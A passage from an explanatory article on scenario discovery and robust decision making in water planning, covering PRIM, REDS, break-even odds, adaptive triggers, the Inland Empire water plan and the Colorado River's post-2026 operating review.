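Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Latin hypercube samples usually avoid it, but futures taken from climate projections keep whatever correlation the climate models produce between temperature and rainfall. Suppose summer temperature and water demand in the town rise and fall almost in step, but only demand affects the shortfall. The coolest futures are then nearly the same as those with the lowest demand, so PRIM may put its limit on temperature instead. That limit would become misleading if the town fitted more efficient taps, because demand would fall without a change in temperature.

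The quasi-p-value check can also mislead when two inputs, such as temperature and demand, are closely correlated. If the box limits both, removing either limit hardly changes the density, because the other still excludes the same futures. Both limits then look unnecessary, but an analyst who drops both at once loses a real condition. It is safer to drop one and repeat the check. The resampling check can hint at the problem, since some reruns will limit temperature and others demand.

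### Limits that shift between samples

Arzamasov and Böhm's 2019 paper shows with a simple example how a small sample affects PRIM. Only two of the five inputs matter, and failure occurs when the first is above 0.6 and the second above 0.8, on scales from 0 to 1. Of 100 runs, nine were true failures. With so few, some edges of the three irrelevant inputs' ranges held no failures by chance, and PRIM trimmed them. PRIM also had to stop when 20 runs were left in its box, so at least 11 of those were not true failures.

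In *REDS*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2021) measured how much boxes shift by taking many samples from the same model, running the same algorithm on each, and dividing the volume that two boxes share by the total volume they cover. With 400 runs, PRIM with carefully chosen settings averaged 47 per cent over 33 test problems. The overlap on individual inputs is higher, because small differences multiply across inputs. The boxes limited about four inputs each, and if the disagreement were spread evenly, each range would overlap by about 84 per cent. Even so, a utility that planned to act when demand passes 115 would want to know that another sample could have put the limit at 112.

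One fix is to run PRIM many times. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, point out that PRIM is a hill climber, so it takes the best step available and can get stuck. For example, if a plan fails when two inputs are both in their upper halves or both in their lower halves, every slice contains the same share of failures, and no slice is better to remove than another. Their version, modelled on random forests, runs PRIM on random resamples of the futures and random subsets of the inputs, and keeps the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density. On three published cases, its boxes performed better on new data than those from ordinary PRIM.

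Arzamasov and Böhm achieved much of the same improvement with less computation by choosing the slice size α through cross-validation. They ran PRIM on four-fifths of the runs, scored the box on the remaining fifth, and kept the α that scored best over all five rotations. At 400 runs, this cut the average number of irrelevant inputs that each box restricted from 2.8 to 0.3. Adding the repeated runs brought it down to 0.07 but raised density by less than a point.

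Kwakkel has also proposed replacing the trimming with a search that optimises coverage, density and the number of inputs a box limits at the same time. This search can find boxes that are not in the single sequence PRIM produces.

### Training a predictor first

REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) attacks the shortage of runs directly:

1. Run the simulation a few hundred times.
2. Train a flexible machine-learning model on those runs to predict which futures fail.
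3. Generate 100,000 new futures and label them with the predictor, without running the simulation.
4. Run PRIM on the new futures.

The predictor can be a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or boosted trees, which add small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Neither gives a rule that people can read, so PRIM is still needed to describe the conditions under which the strategy fails.

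REDS improves PRIM's estimates of the share of failures in thin slices, which are poor when runs are few. In the five-input example with 400 runs, the first slice off an irrelevant input holds 20 runs, and the true share of failures in it is 8 per cent. In Arzamasov and Böhm's experiments, PRIM's typical error in estimating that share was about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when it used 100,000 futures labelled by a random forest. The remaining error comes almost entirely from the predictor, so REDS helps whenever the predictor's error is smaller than the sampling error it replaces.

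The main test covered 32 mathematical functions and one simulation of an electricity grid. It used 50 samples of each size for every problem and 20,000 new points for scoring. The table gives averages for the last box in PRIM's sequence. The REDS column shows results for the version with boosted trees, which did best.

| Measure | Runs | PRIM, α fixed at 5% | PRIM, α tuned | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
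| Density | 200 | 72% | 78% | 86% |
| Density | 400 | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Density | 800 | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Overlap between samples | 200 | 41% | 45% | 51% |
| Overlap between samples | 400 | 43% | 47% | 54% |
| Overlap between samples | 800 | 45% | 49% | 56% |

REDS with 400 runs beat tuned PRIM with 800 on density, and on overlap it needed only 200 runs to do so. Arzamasov and Böhm therefore estimate that REDS saves 50 to 75 per cent of the runs. Their 2019 paper claimed a saving of about 75 per cent, but it compared REDS with PRIM at a fixed α, and some of that advantage disappears when PRIM is tuned too. The gains were largest for problems with many inputs. REDS needs extra computing, but it saves time overall when a single simulation run takes more than about two seconds.

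I would trust these figures for problems like the ones tested, where failures made up between 8 and 67 per cent of the futures. A planner worried about a disaster that occupies 1 per cent of the space can't assume the same saving. If none of the 400 runs falls in a narrow failure region, the predictor will label that region safe, even when it labels 100,000 points. PRIM calculates its density from those predicted labels, so the density also needs checking with real runs.

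Another way to use fewer runs is to choose them as the analysis proceeds. Torres Lahoz and colleagues studied the conditions under which planting more vegetation would fail to reduce stress in Copenhagen, using a model trained on people's emotional responses in an outdoor experiment in Lisbon. Their adaptive version of PRIM draws a box, picks the next run from its border or interior, and draws the box again. This concentrates runs where the box's limits are uncertain. But because the runs are no longer spread evenly, coverage and density calculated from them lose their usual meaning, and the analyst needs a separate, evenly spread sample to measure either one.

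### Good practice now

*Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2025) compares the available methods on interpretability, flexibility and accuracy, and ties interpretability to the purpose of the analysis. It distinguishes five purposes, including choosing between policies and building a system for adapting over time. A town that wants triggers for changing its plan needs limits on things it can measure every year, which favours a box. A town that only wants to compare two plans might accept a logistic regression. Bonham's dissertation, which has a chapter with the same title, recommends settling the purpose and audience first, considering futures that fill the space evenly, and defining failure together with the stakeholders. It also warns that more flexible methods are not always more accurate.

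For most studies, the evidence favours PRIM with a tuned α, plus any combined quantity that the analyst can name in plain words. A predictor is worth adding when each run takes a lot of computing time. Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that n^(1/k) should be at least 1.5 to 3, where n is the number of runs and k the number of inputs. The town's 1,000 runs with ten inputs give 2.0. With thirty inputs, reaching 1.5 would take about 190,000 runs, but the rule is probably too strict when only a few inputs matter, which is common.

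Whatever the algorithm, the analyst should score the final box on runs that were not used to find it. In one of Arzamasov and Böhm's demonstrations, scoring on the original runs made two versions of an algorithm look better than they were and ranked them in the wrong order. The town could simulate 200 new futures inside its smaller box, where 90 per cent had failed, and measure the density to within about 2 points either way (one standard error). Another 200 outside the box, where 5.3 per cent had failed, would measure that share to within 1.6 points, which still leaves the coverage anywhere from about 70 to 81 per cent. Those 400 runs add 40 per cent to the computing time, and a team whose simulation takes a day per run will have to use a rougher check.

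## From failure conditions to better strategies

Once the analysts have described a scenario such as "crowded and dry", the parties can ask how likely it would have to be before protection is worth paying for. They can also look for a plan that costs little now and changes course if the scenario starts to come true.

### Break-even odds

The first town's pipeline paid for itself if the chance of a crowded and dry 2050 was above 25 per cent. That sum was simple because the pipeline prevented every failure. Most alternatives only reduce the damage. Suppose the existing plan has an average regret of $300 million inside the scenario and none outside it, while a hedged plan has a regret of $20 million inside and $70 million outside. If p is the probability of the scenario, the expected regrets in millions of dollars are:

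- existing plan: 300p + 0 × (1 − p) = 300p
- hedged plan: 20p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 50p

The two plans have equal expected regret when 350p = 70, so p = 20 per cent. At 10 per cent the existing plan's expected regret is lower, 30 against 65. At 40 per cent the hedged plan's is lower, 50 against 120. In general, if hedging reduces regret by a inside the scenario and increases it by b outside, the break-even probability is b / (a + b). Here a is 280 and b is 70, which gives 70 / 350, or 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4).

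Suppose hedging is worthwhile when the chance of the failure conditions occurring is above 20 per cent. Two board members who put that chance at 25 and 70 per cent should both vote to hedge, so they don't need to resolve their difference. If their estimates are 10 and 25 per cent, they need to resolve only whether the chance is above 20 per cent.

As shown earlier, adding a strategy to the comparison can change how the others rank by regret, but it doesn't change the break-even odds between them. If a new plan costs $10 million less inside the scenario than any other, the two regrets there rise to $310 million and $30 million, but the gap between them is still $280 million and the break-even probability stays at 20 per cent.

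The box's coverage affects the break-even probability. A quarter of the failures lay outside the town's smaller box, so the existing plan's regret outside the scenario is unlikely to be zero. If that regret averages $15 million, the break-even probability falls to 16 per cent. The formula also compares only averages, and a town that a $300 million loss would bankrupt might sensibly hedge even if the scenario's probability were 5 per cent.

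RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* applies this reasoning to the El Dorado Irrigation District, a California water supplier. The district's system was highly reliable if the climate stayed as it had been and the long-term plan succeeded, but not if the climate changed or new supplies did not materialize. Using water more efficiently and adding surface storage could reduce some of these vulnerabilities. The study shows how the district can decide whether to take these measures based on how likely it thinks the vulnerable conditions are.

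### Hedging, shaping and waiting for a sign

The parties can also compare hedging with shaping actions, which make the scenario itself less likely. Suppose a $10 million subsidy for water-saving taps would halve the chance of the crowded and dry scenario. With the subsidy, the existing plan has an expected regret of 300 × p/2 + 10, or 150p + 10. This beats the existing plan alone if p is above about 7 per cent, and the hedged plan if p is below 30 per cent. The calculation undervalues the subsidy a little, because a crowded and dry future probably costs the town something under any plan, which regret leaves out.

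An adaptive strategy combines near-term actions with rules for changing course. Planners monitor one or more signposts, each with a trigger value, and take contingent actions when a signpost passes its trigger. Haasnoot (2012) describes the signposts of Assumption-Based Planning as a first step towards this kind of policy. Later work on "adaptive policymaking" paired signposts with triggers, which specify when planners should reconsider the policy.

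To test such a rule, analysts put it inside the simulation. In each future, the computer does the following:

1. It moves forward a year and calculates supply, demand and any shortage.
2. It updates the signpost, using only the years simulated so far.
3. If the signpost has passed its trigger, it starts the contingent action and adds the extra water once construction is finished.
4. It repeats this to the end of the period and adds up the costs.

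The second step matters most because a rule with direct access to the future's inputs would always produce the correct action, and the board would learn nothing from the test about how the rule would work in practice.

Analysts then run the rule with different trigger values. Suppose the town watches its reserve, the amount by which available supply exceeds demand, and tests three triggers in 1,000 futures. It needs the pipeline in 200 of those futures. The pipeline costs $150 million, and not having it in time costs $600 million.

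| Build when reserve falls below | Built in time | Needed but not in time | Built needlessly | Average cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of demand | 120 | 80 | 20 | 69 |
| 5% of demand | 170 | 30 | 90 | 57 |
| 10% of demand | 190 | 10 | 300 | 79.5 |

The middle trigger has the lowest average cost, 57, but that average again relies on a hidden prior because it treats the 1,000 futures as equally likely. Break-even odds give a better reason for choosing the middle trigger. If each trigger keeps its rates of missed and needless building, the 0 per cent trigger is the cheapest when the chance of needing the pipeline is below about 10 per cent, and the 10 per cent trigger is the cheapest when that chance is above about 47 per cent. The middle trigger is the cheapest across the wide range in between.

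### What makes a signpost usable

A signpost has to give early warning and seldom be wrong. Somebody also has to measure it regularly, and the parties have to trust the figures. The rate at which rain soaks into an aquifer may determine whether a plan fails, but it is much harder to measure than the level of a reservoir.

The longer the response takes, the earlier the signal must come. With the recycling plant at full output and the river at 90, the first town's plan fails when demand passes about 122. If demand grows by 1 per cent a year and the pipeline takes five years to build, the town must start building when demand reaches 122 / 1.01⁵, or about 116. If building takes fifteen years, it must start at about 105, soon after the plan begins, when demand has grown so little that waiting for the trigger hardly differs from building now.

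Avoiding false alarms usually means waiting longer. Suppose the town's reserve averages 10 per cent of demand, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 8 points, and the trigger is zero. The reserve would fall below zero by chance about one year in nine, so a town that reacted to single years would almost certainly build needlessly within 25 years. If it checked a five-year average every five years, the chance of a false alarm over the same period would be about 1 per cent, provided that dry years did not cluster.

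Averaging over five years delays detection. If the average reserve suddenly dropped to −5 per cent, the five-year average would take four years to fall below zero. A check three years after the drop would miss it, and the next check would come five years later.

Raso (2019) proposes criteria for choosing signposts, tests them on a hypothetical flood protection policy for the Niger River, and examines what may keep planners from learning from the data. Extreme floods are rare, so a few decades of records may not show whether they are getting worse. New Zealand guidance from the Deep South Challenge, *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), distinguishes signals, which are warnings, from triggers, which mark the point where a decision is needed. It advises planners to test how sensitive both are to different scenarios. Planners can tolerate more errors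 in signals than in triggers, because a town may respond to a signal with only a study or a permit application.

### The Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells imported water wholesale and treats wastewater in western San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles. When RAND studied it, the agency served about 800,000 people and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. It got 56 per cent of its water from the ground, 32 per cent from imports and 1 per cent from recycling. Its 2005 plan aimed to raise groundwater use by 75 per cent by 2025 and to recycle about 70,000 acre-feet a year, more than six times as much as before. The plan assumed the climate would not change.

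RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how the researchers tested it. They adapted a water-balance simulation called WEAP to the agency's area. Climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined the projections of 21 climate models, giving more weight to models that reproduced the past well and agreed with the other models. They expected summers to be 0.1 to about 2 degrees Celsius warmer by 2030, and winter rain and snow to decrease by up to about 20 per cent or increase by up to about 10 per cent. The scientists then resampled local weather records to create hundreds of monthly sequences that followed these trends but varied from year to year as the local weather does.

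The researchers ran the plan in 200 futures, all with declining precipitation. The futures varied in the agency's progress on recycling and replenishment, the response of the groundwater basin, future water use, the effect of climate change on imports, and costs. For each future, the model calculated the present value of supply and shortage costs over 35 years. It priced shortages at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports, the likely price of extra imported water in a drought, assuming that water would be available to buy.

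The performance threshold was $3.75 billion, about 20 per cent above what the plan would cost if all its assumptions held. The plan's cost exceeded this threshold in about 120 of the 200 futures. In one of them it reached $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages. This 60 per cent is not the probability that the plan will fail, because the researchers had left out every future in which precipitation held steady or rose, and the plan performed well in those.

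Scenario discovery found three conditions that together made high costs likely:

- a large decline in precipitation;
- a large effect of climate change on imported supplies;
- any reduction in the amount of rain reaching the Chino groundwater basin.

Lempert (2008) reports in the slides *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* that these conditions explain 70 per cent of the high-cost cases. That figure is probably the coverage, in which case about 36 high-cost futures lie outside the scenario. The conditions all concern climate and hydrology, not whether the agency would meet its recycling and replenishment goals, although the researchers had asked its planners and local people how likely that was.

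The researchers compared nine plans. Five were static: the 2005 plan and four versions of it that added some combination of more efficient water use, faster recycling, more groundwater replenishment and a larger programme for storing imported water for dry years. Under the other four, the agency would check every five years whether its average supply reserve over the previous five years was below a threshold. If it was, the agency would invest in efficiency and capture more storm water to refill the aquifer.

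| Plan | Futures costing more than $3.75 billion |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never changed | about 120 of 200 |
| 2005 plan with the five-year rule | about 30 |
| 2005 plan with all the additions made at once | almost none |

Lempert and Groves (2010) published the analysis as a journal article, *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change*. According to MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a policy briefing on adaptation, each adaptive plan failed in fewer futures than its static counterpart. The plan that Lempert and Groves found promising immediately expands dry-year storage and speeds up recycling, then follows the rule. It eliminates more than 80 per cent of the high-cost outcomes, leaving fewer than 24.

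The drop from 120 to 30 is the study's best-known result, but the last row of the table shows that making all the additions at once prevented more failures than waiting for a trigger. It probably cost less too, because the agency expected local sources and efficiency to be cheaper than imports in the future. The model therefore gave the agency no reason to wait. RAND gives reasons from outside the model, such as the staff time and political capital that an aggressive programme would use up. These may be good reasons, but nobody quantified them, so the study cannot show how large they must be to justify waiting.

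The agency's signpost was well chosen in that it followed the reserve instead of the three conditions in the scenario, so it would react to trouble from any cause, including in the expensive futures outside the box. It would also react to improvements, such as slower population growth. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) put the population served at about 875,000, well short of the pace needed to add 300,000 by 2025. A rule tied only to rainfall would not have reflected this, but the reserve depends on demand as well as supply. The signpost's weakness is that a five-year average can't easily distinguish a long drought from a lasting decline, and the two call for different remedies. The RAND researchers found that dry-year storage helps in a temporary drought but not when precipitation falls permanently.

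### What the workshop participants said

Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008), in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, describe four workshops at which agency managers, technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives saw the results. In the first three, the researchers compared conventional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and scenario discovery, and surveyed the participants along the way.

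The conventional scenarios combined each of two climates with success or failure in meeting the plan's goals. In the hotter, drier climate, the agency had shortages in 19 per cent of years if it met its goals and 42 per cent if it did not. In the slightly warmer and wetter climate, it had no shortages either way. These four cases were a clear argument for meeting the goals, and Lempert acknowledges that they gave the agency much of the information it needed.

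| Statement in the survey | Conventional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | agree somewhat | agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | agree somewhat | agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | agree somewhat | disagree strongly |

Scenario discovery also started a discussion of adaptive strategies. But a method meant to help people reach agreement has a serious problem if its users firmly say they could not explain it to decision makers.

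Knopman, Lempert and colleagues (2008) describe the fourth workshop, where participants saw the comparison of adaptive plans. Afterwards, 35 per cent said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, 40 per cent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75 per cent had more confidence in the planners' ability to manage them. Support for early investment in efficiency also rose. Participants gave these answers straight after the presentation, to the people who had made it, and there was no comparison group.

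The 40 per cent is slightly worrying because the analysis contained no new evidence about how likely a drier climate was. Participants had looked at a chart of 200 futures, 120 of them expensive and none of them wet, and some may have read it as a forecast. Others may have learned how little drying it would take to cause trouble, which is a legitimate reason to raise the estimate.

According to Lempert, the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency soon, monitor the results and adapt later, though this is the researchers' account of their own influence. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, the agency's partner in the dry-year storage programme, has since taken a similar approach. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes an RDM study, completed in early 2020, that stress-tested the district's long-term plan and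 outlined how monitoring could guide changes to it.

### Letting a computer propose the strategies

People wrote the Inland Empire's nine plans by hand. With five possible investments, several trigger values and several possible dates, thousands of plans are possible, and the best may be one that nobody thought of. Many-objective RDM, which Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for good plans, much as Robalino and Lempert used a genetic algorithm to choose their futures. The algorithm can vary the triggers too, so the search also tunes a plan's rules.

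When the parties care about several things at once, one plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The algorithm looks for the Pareto set, the plans that no other plan dominates, so the parties don't have to agree beforehand on how much money it is worth spending to avoid a day of water restrictions. The analysts then run these plans through the ensemble, score their robustness and use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which the promising ones fail.

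The algorithm can rule out fewer plans as the parties add measures. If scores on different measures are unrelated, the chance that one of two plans dominates the other is 50 per cent with two measures, but only about 3 per cent with six. A search with many objectives can therefore return hundreds of plans, from which people still have to choose.

In the original form of the method, the search uses a single best-estimate future, and the other futures come in only afterwards. This can discard the wrong plans, as in this invented case:

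| Plan | Cost, $ million | Shortage in expected future | Shortage in dry future |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 8% | 30% |
| Q | 80 | 4% | 18% |
| R | 85 | 5% | 6% |
| S | 120 | 1% | 5% |

In the expected future, Q dominates R because it is cheaper and has a smaller shortage, so the search drops R. Yet R costs only $5 million more than Q and has a third of Q's shortage in a dry future, and many boards would prefer it. The search would keep R if it also included the dry future, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of futures. At a second per run, testing 100,000 plans takes about 28 hours in one future and 58 days in 50.

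A search also tends to favor plans that score well only because of quirks in the model. If the model omits political opposition to raising water prices every year, the algorithm may well recommend annual increases. The analyst should test the winning plans in futures that the search did not use and have somebody who runs a water system review them.

The four North Carolina utilities that Herman and colleagues studied later used many-objective RDM to link daily operations with long-term construction. The method gave them triggers based on the current risk of failure instead of fixed operating rules, and it replaced their fixed construction schedules with sequences that depend on how conditions develop.

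### Pathways

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a related method, is built around such sequences. For each action, planners identify the conditions under which it will stop meeting the objectives, called a tipping point, and the actions that would still be open then. They show the results in a diagram like a metro map, where each line is an action and each station is a chance to transfer to another.

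In the first town, the recycling plant reaches its tipping point when demand is about 122 with the river at 90, or 111 with the river at 80. The date depends on how fast demand and the river change. With the river still at 90, the plant reaches its tipping point after about 20 years if demand grows by 1 per cent a year, and after about 40 if it grows by half a per cent. The map would show a transfer from the plant to the pipeline that is open only while the land for the pipeline is still available. Buying the land early, the hedging action in the opening example, keeps that transfer open.

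RDM's failure conditions can supply the tipping points for a pathways map and suggest what to monitor. RDM's ensemble can also test a whole pathway, including the risk that the trigger comes too late. The map shows the order of the actions and which early choices rule out later ones, information that a PRIM box does not contain.

Planners have used pathways in delta protection plans in the Netherlands, Bangladesh and New Zealand. Under the New Zealand guidance from the Deep South Challenge, planners use public engagement to define the thresholds they want to avoid before they choose signals or triggers. That order makes sense because a trigger is a commitment to act, and people are more likely to honor it if they had a say in what it is meant to prevent.

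## The Colorado River, 2010 to 2026

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people, and it matters a great deal there whether people will act on an agreed trigger. The 1922 Colorado River Compact allots 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 maf a year.

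The Colorado River Compact overestimated how much water the river would supply. According to the Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the compact's figures were based on an estimated average inflow of about 18 million acre-feet (maf) a year between 1906 and 1921. Inflow averaged 12.9 maf a year from 2000 to 2024, while water use and evaporation consumed 13.1 maf a year from 2020 to 2024. Water stored in Lake Powell, on the Utah–Arizona border, and Lake Mead, downstream of it, has made up the difference, and both reservoirs are now very low.

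### The Basin Study

In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the big dams, began the Colorado River Basin Study, which they published in 2012. Reclamation first hired RAND to try RDM on the basin, then adopted the method for the study's work on vulnerabilities and remedies.

The analysts combined 1,959 flow sequences, drawn from historical records, tree rings and climate models, with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. They ran each future through the Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS), Reclamation's planning model, which simulates 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. The vulnerability analysis concentrated on two thresholds. For the Upper Basin, the flow past Lees Ferry in northern Arizona, near the boundary between the basins, had to average at least 7.5 maf a year over every ten-year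 period. For the Lower Basin, the surface of Lake Mead had to stay above 1,000 feet.

Scenario discovery showed that the Lower Basin was vulnerable when the river's long-run average flow was below 15 maf and the period included an eight-year drought averaging below 13 maf. The study called this scenario Low Historical Supply because such conditions had occurred in the historical record. The climate projections were all at least 2 degrees Fahrenheit (1.1 Celsius) warmer than the past, and in them the Lower Basin was vulnerable unless precipitation rose by at least 5 per cent. The Upper Basin failed under a different scenario, Declining Supply, which appeared only in projections of the future.

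The drought part of the Lower Basin's condition has since been met, because the river averaged only 11.8 maf a year from 2012 to 2021. If the long run means the study's 49 years, the river would have to average 15.8 maf a year from 2022 to 2060 to avoid meeting the long-run part.

The parties then assembled four portfolios of remedies. Portfolio B concentrated on reliable supply and portfolio C on the environment. Portfolio A included every option in B or C, and portfolio D included only the options in both. These included desalination, wastewater reuse, and conservation in cities and on farms. In CRSS, each portfolio was an adaptive strategy. Every year, a simulated manager checked the levels of both lakes and the last five years of flow, and started the next most cost-effective option whenever they dropped below set triggers.

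In the Declining Supply futures, portfolios A and B left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. C cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. D included only options that most parties accepted, which limited both its cost and its benefit. The study did not choose among the portfolios, and the states then developed the options that looked worthwhile in most futures. Even portfolio A was not enough in many futures.

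### A planner who changes her mind

Bloom (2015) extended the study by asking how a planner should revise her plans as she observes the river's flows. He first tested portfolio A with more and less aggressive triggers, measuring regret as the extra water a strategy would have needed to hold Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Adaptive versions did better than changing nothing or building everything at once, but still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. No set of triggers was best in every future, so the choice depended partly on what a planner believed about the river.

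Bloom modelled those beliefs with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a type of future S after someone observes data D:

P(S | D) = P(D | S) P(S) / Σₖ P(D | k) P(k),

where the sum runs over all the types of future. In his example, a planner in 2012 gives a 50 per cent chance to Declining Supply, 25 per cent to a worse version called Severely Declining Supply, and 25 per cent to everything else. The simulated river then flows normally until 2020 and declines for decades. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "everything else", but she has not yet fully accepted that she is in the worst case, which is the true one.

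The table shows the arithmetic with invented likelihoods for a very dry decade and a second, more optimistic planner.

| | Severely declining | Declining | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a very dry decade in such futures | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| First planner, at the start | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| First planner, after one very dry decade | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| First planner, after two | 66% | 33% | below 1% |
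| Second planner, at the start | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Second planner, after one very dry decade | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Second planner, after two | 44% | 55% | 1% |

Bloom found that once the chance of Severely Declining Supply reaches about 30 per cent, the Basin Study's options will probably not be enough, and the basin needs larger changes such as water markets, new pricing and new technology. The first planner in the table passes that point after one dry decade and the second only after two, so they would disagree for ten years about what to do. If an analyst gets the likelihoods in the top row by counting futures in an ensemble, the results again depend on the hidden weighting of the sample.

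Bloom used this to draw up a timetable. If the basin continued on a similar course, it would need 2.1 maf a year of new supply or savings by 2030. If by then the flows and the planners' beliefs pointed to the worst case, it would need more than 3.6 maf in the following decade.

### The review for 2026

The 2007 rules for operating the two lakes expire at the end of 2026, so Reclamation had to write new ones. US law requires an agency to first publish an environmental review of its options, as a draft for public comment and then in a final version. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the January 2026 draft, describes the method.

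The Bureau of Reclamation had particular reason to stop planning from a forecast because it had been funding research into better predictions of the river since 2004, with limited success. In its final review, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), Reclamation acknowledges that probabilistic projections in earlier planning did not convey the real risks and contributed to weak protection against the drought.

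The Bureau of Reclamation built the new ensemble by statistically subsampling 400 flow sequences from five existing ensembles. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) explains that this "super ensemble" was meant to find the conditions that lead to bad results, not to predict the river's flow. Reclamation combined the sequences with three starting levels of storage to make 1,200 futures, which ran from 2027 to 2060.

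Experts on each affected resource, from hydropower to fish, helped to define what counted as acceptable. Each goal combined a quantity, a threshold, a direction and a frequency. One goal, for example, was to keep Lake Powell's monthly level above 3,500 feet in 100 per cent of months. Robustness was the share of futures in which a plan met the goal. The draft contains more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability across 17 resources, and each resource took three to six meetings.

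The agency also put a simplified analysis on a public website. Users could choose among hundreds of operating strategies or invent their own, test them against thousands of possible futures, and set their own thresholds. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The tool strongly influenced Maximum Operational Flexibility, a plan that grew out of a proposal by conservation groups. The National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool to set the goals behind another plan, Enhanced Coordination.

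Reclamation searched for failure conditions with an unusually simple form of PRIM, the box-trimming algorithm. It gave PRIM one of 15 flow statistics at a time, such as the driest single year or the average of the driest ten-year period. With one input and one side to trim, PRIM's box is a single cut-off. The analysts chose each cut-off so that, as nearly as possible, 90 per cent of the futures on its good side met the goal. They then kept the statistic that predicted failure most accurately on average across the plans.

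The 90 per cent therefore applies to futures above the cut-off, and the failure rate below it can be quite different. Suppose a plan meets its goal in 420 of the 1,200 futures. If 430 futures lie above the cut-off and the plan succeeds in 387 of them, it fails in 737 of the 770 below, or 96 per cent. A more robust plan might meet the goal in 972 futures. If 1,000 lie above its cut-off and it succeeds in 900 of those, it fails in only 128 of the 200 below, or 64 per cent. Reclamation would describe both plans as likely to fail below the cut-off.

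Using one statistic also leaves out combinations of a long-run average and a drought, like those the Basin Study found. Reclamation accepted this to make the results easy to interpret, since a water manager can quickly compare a single flow figure with the historical record.

### Why 11.9 million acre-feet matters

The draft's clearest example concerns the Supply Driven plan, which would release from Lake Powell each year about 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. Natural flow is the amount of water that would pass Lees Ferry if nobody upstream stored or used any. The plan seems sensible because releases shrink when the river does.

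Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, cannot generate electricity when the lake is below 3,490 feet, and it may not be able to send enough water downstream reliably. The 3,500-foot threshold leaves a ten-foot margin. According to the PRIM results, the Supply Driven plan is likely to let the lake drop below 3,500 feet if the driest ten-year period averages less than 11.9 maf. The driest ten years on record at the time, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf, so a repeat of that decade would probably be enough to make the plan fail.

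A rough calculation shows why the cut-off falls where it does. At a natural flow of 11.8 maf a year, the plan releases about 7.7 maf and the Upper Basin uses about 3.8 maf (the Interior Department's average for 2020 to 2024). That leaves about 0.3 maf a year to cover upstream evaporation and refill the lake. Over ten years the lake at best stays roughly level, with no reserve for the decade's worst years. The three-year average makes this worse at the start of a drought, because releases still reflect the wetter years before it.

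The Bureau of Reclamation calls this powerful information because it does not depend on any one set of flow sequences correctly representing the future. That is largely right, since the result is a condition under which the strategy fails, not a count of failures.

The margin between 11.9 and 11.8 is less than 1 per cent, though, and a different sample of futures or an accuracy rule of 85 per cent could easily have moved the cut-off by more than that. Starting storage is not among the 15 statistics, so one cut-off covers all three starting levels. A lake that starts emptier would fall to 3,500 feet in a milder drought. Duhownik reports in *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts* that by October 2026 Lake Powell was at 22 per cent of capacity and Lake Mead at 27 per cent. The safest reading is that a decade about as dry as the worst on record causes the Supply Driven plan to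 fail, and that low starting storage makes failure more likely.

### From the draft to the final review

The public could comment until 2 March 2026. Six Colorado River specialists (Castle, Fleck and colleagues, 2026) wrote that they were especially impressed by the effort to compare policies under deep uncertainty about the flow, and called the work novel. The Imperial Irrigation District, a large user of the water, was more concerned with legal rights. It told Reclamation that the standard for judging any plan was whether it complied with the Law of the River, the compacts, statutes, court decisions and contracts that govern the Colorado.

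The final review, published at the end of July 2026, changed some of the figures. The cut-off for the Supply Driven plan rose from 11.9 to 12.5 maf, but the two cut-offs are defined differently, so the rise does not mean that the plan got worse. The draft's figure refers to the driest ten-year period in a simulation that runs to 2060. The final figure refers to the average flow from 2027 to 2036 and to whether the lake drops below 3,500 feet at least once in those years. A drought that begins in 2027 hits lakes that are already low, which probably explains part of the difference.

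The table gives the final review's results for the main plans. The planned cuts include assumed reductions to Mexico.

| Plan | Largest planned cut, maf a year | Powell likely to fall below 3,500 feet if flow averages at most | Mead likely to fall below 975 feet if flow averages at most | Futures in which Powell never falls below 3,500 feet, 2027–2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 4% |
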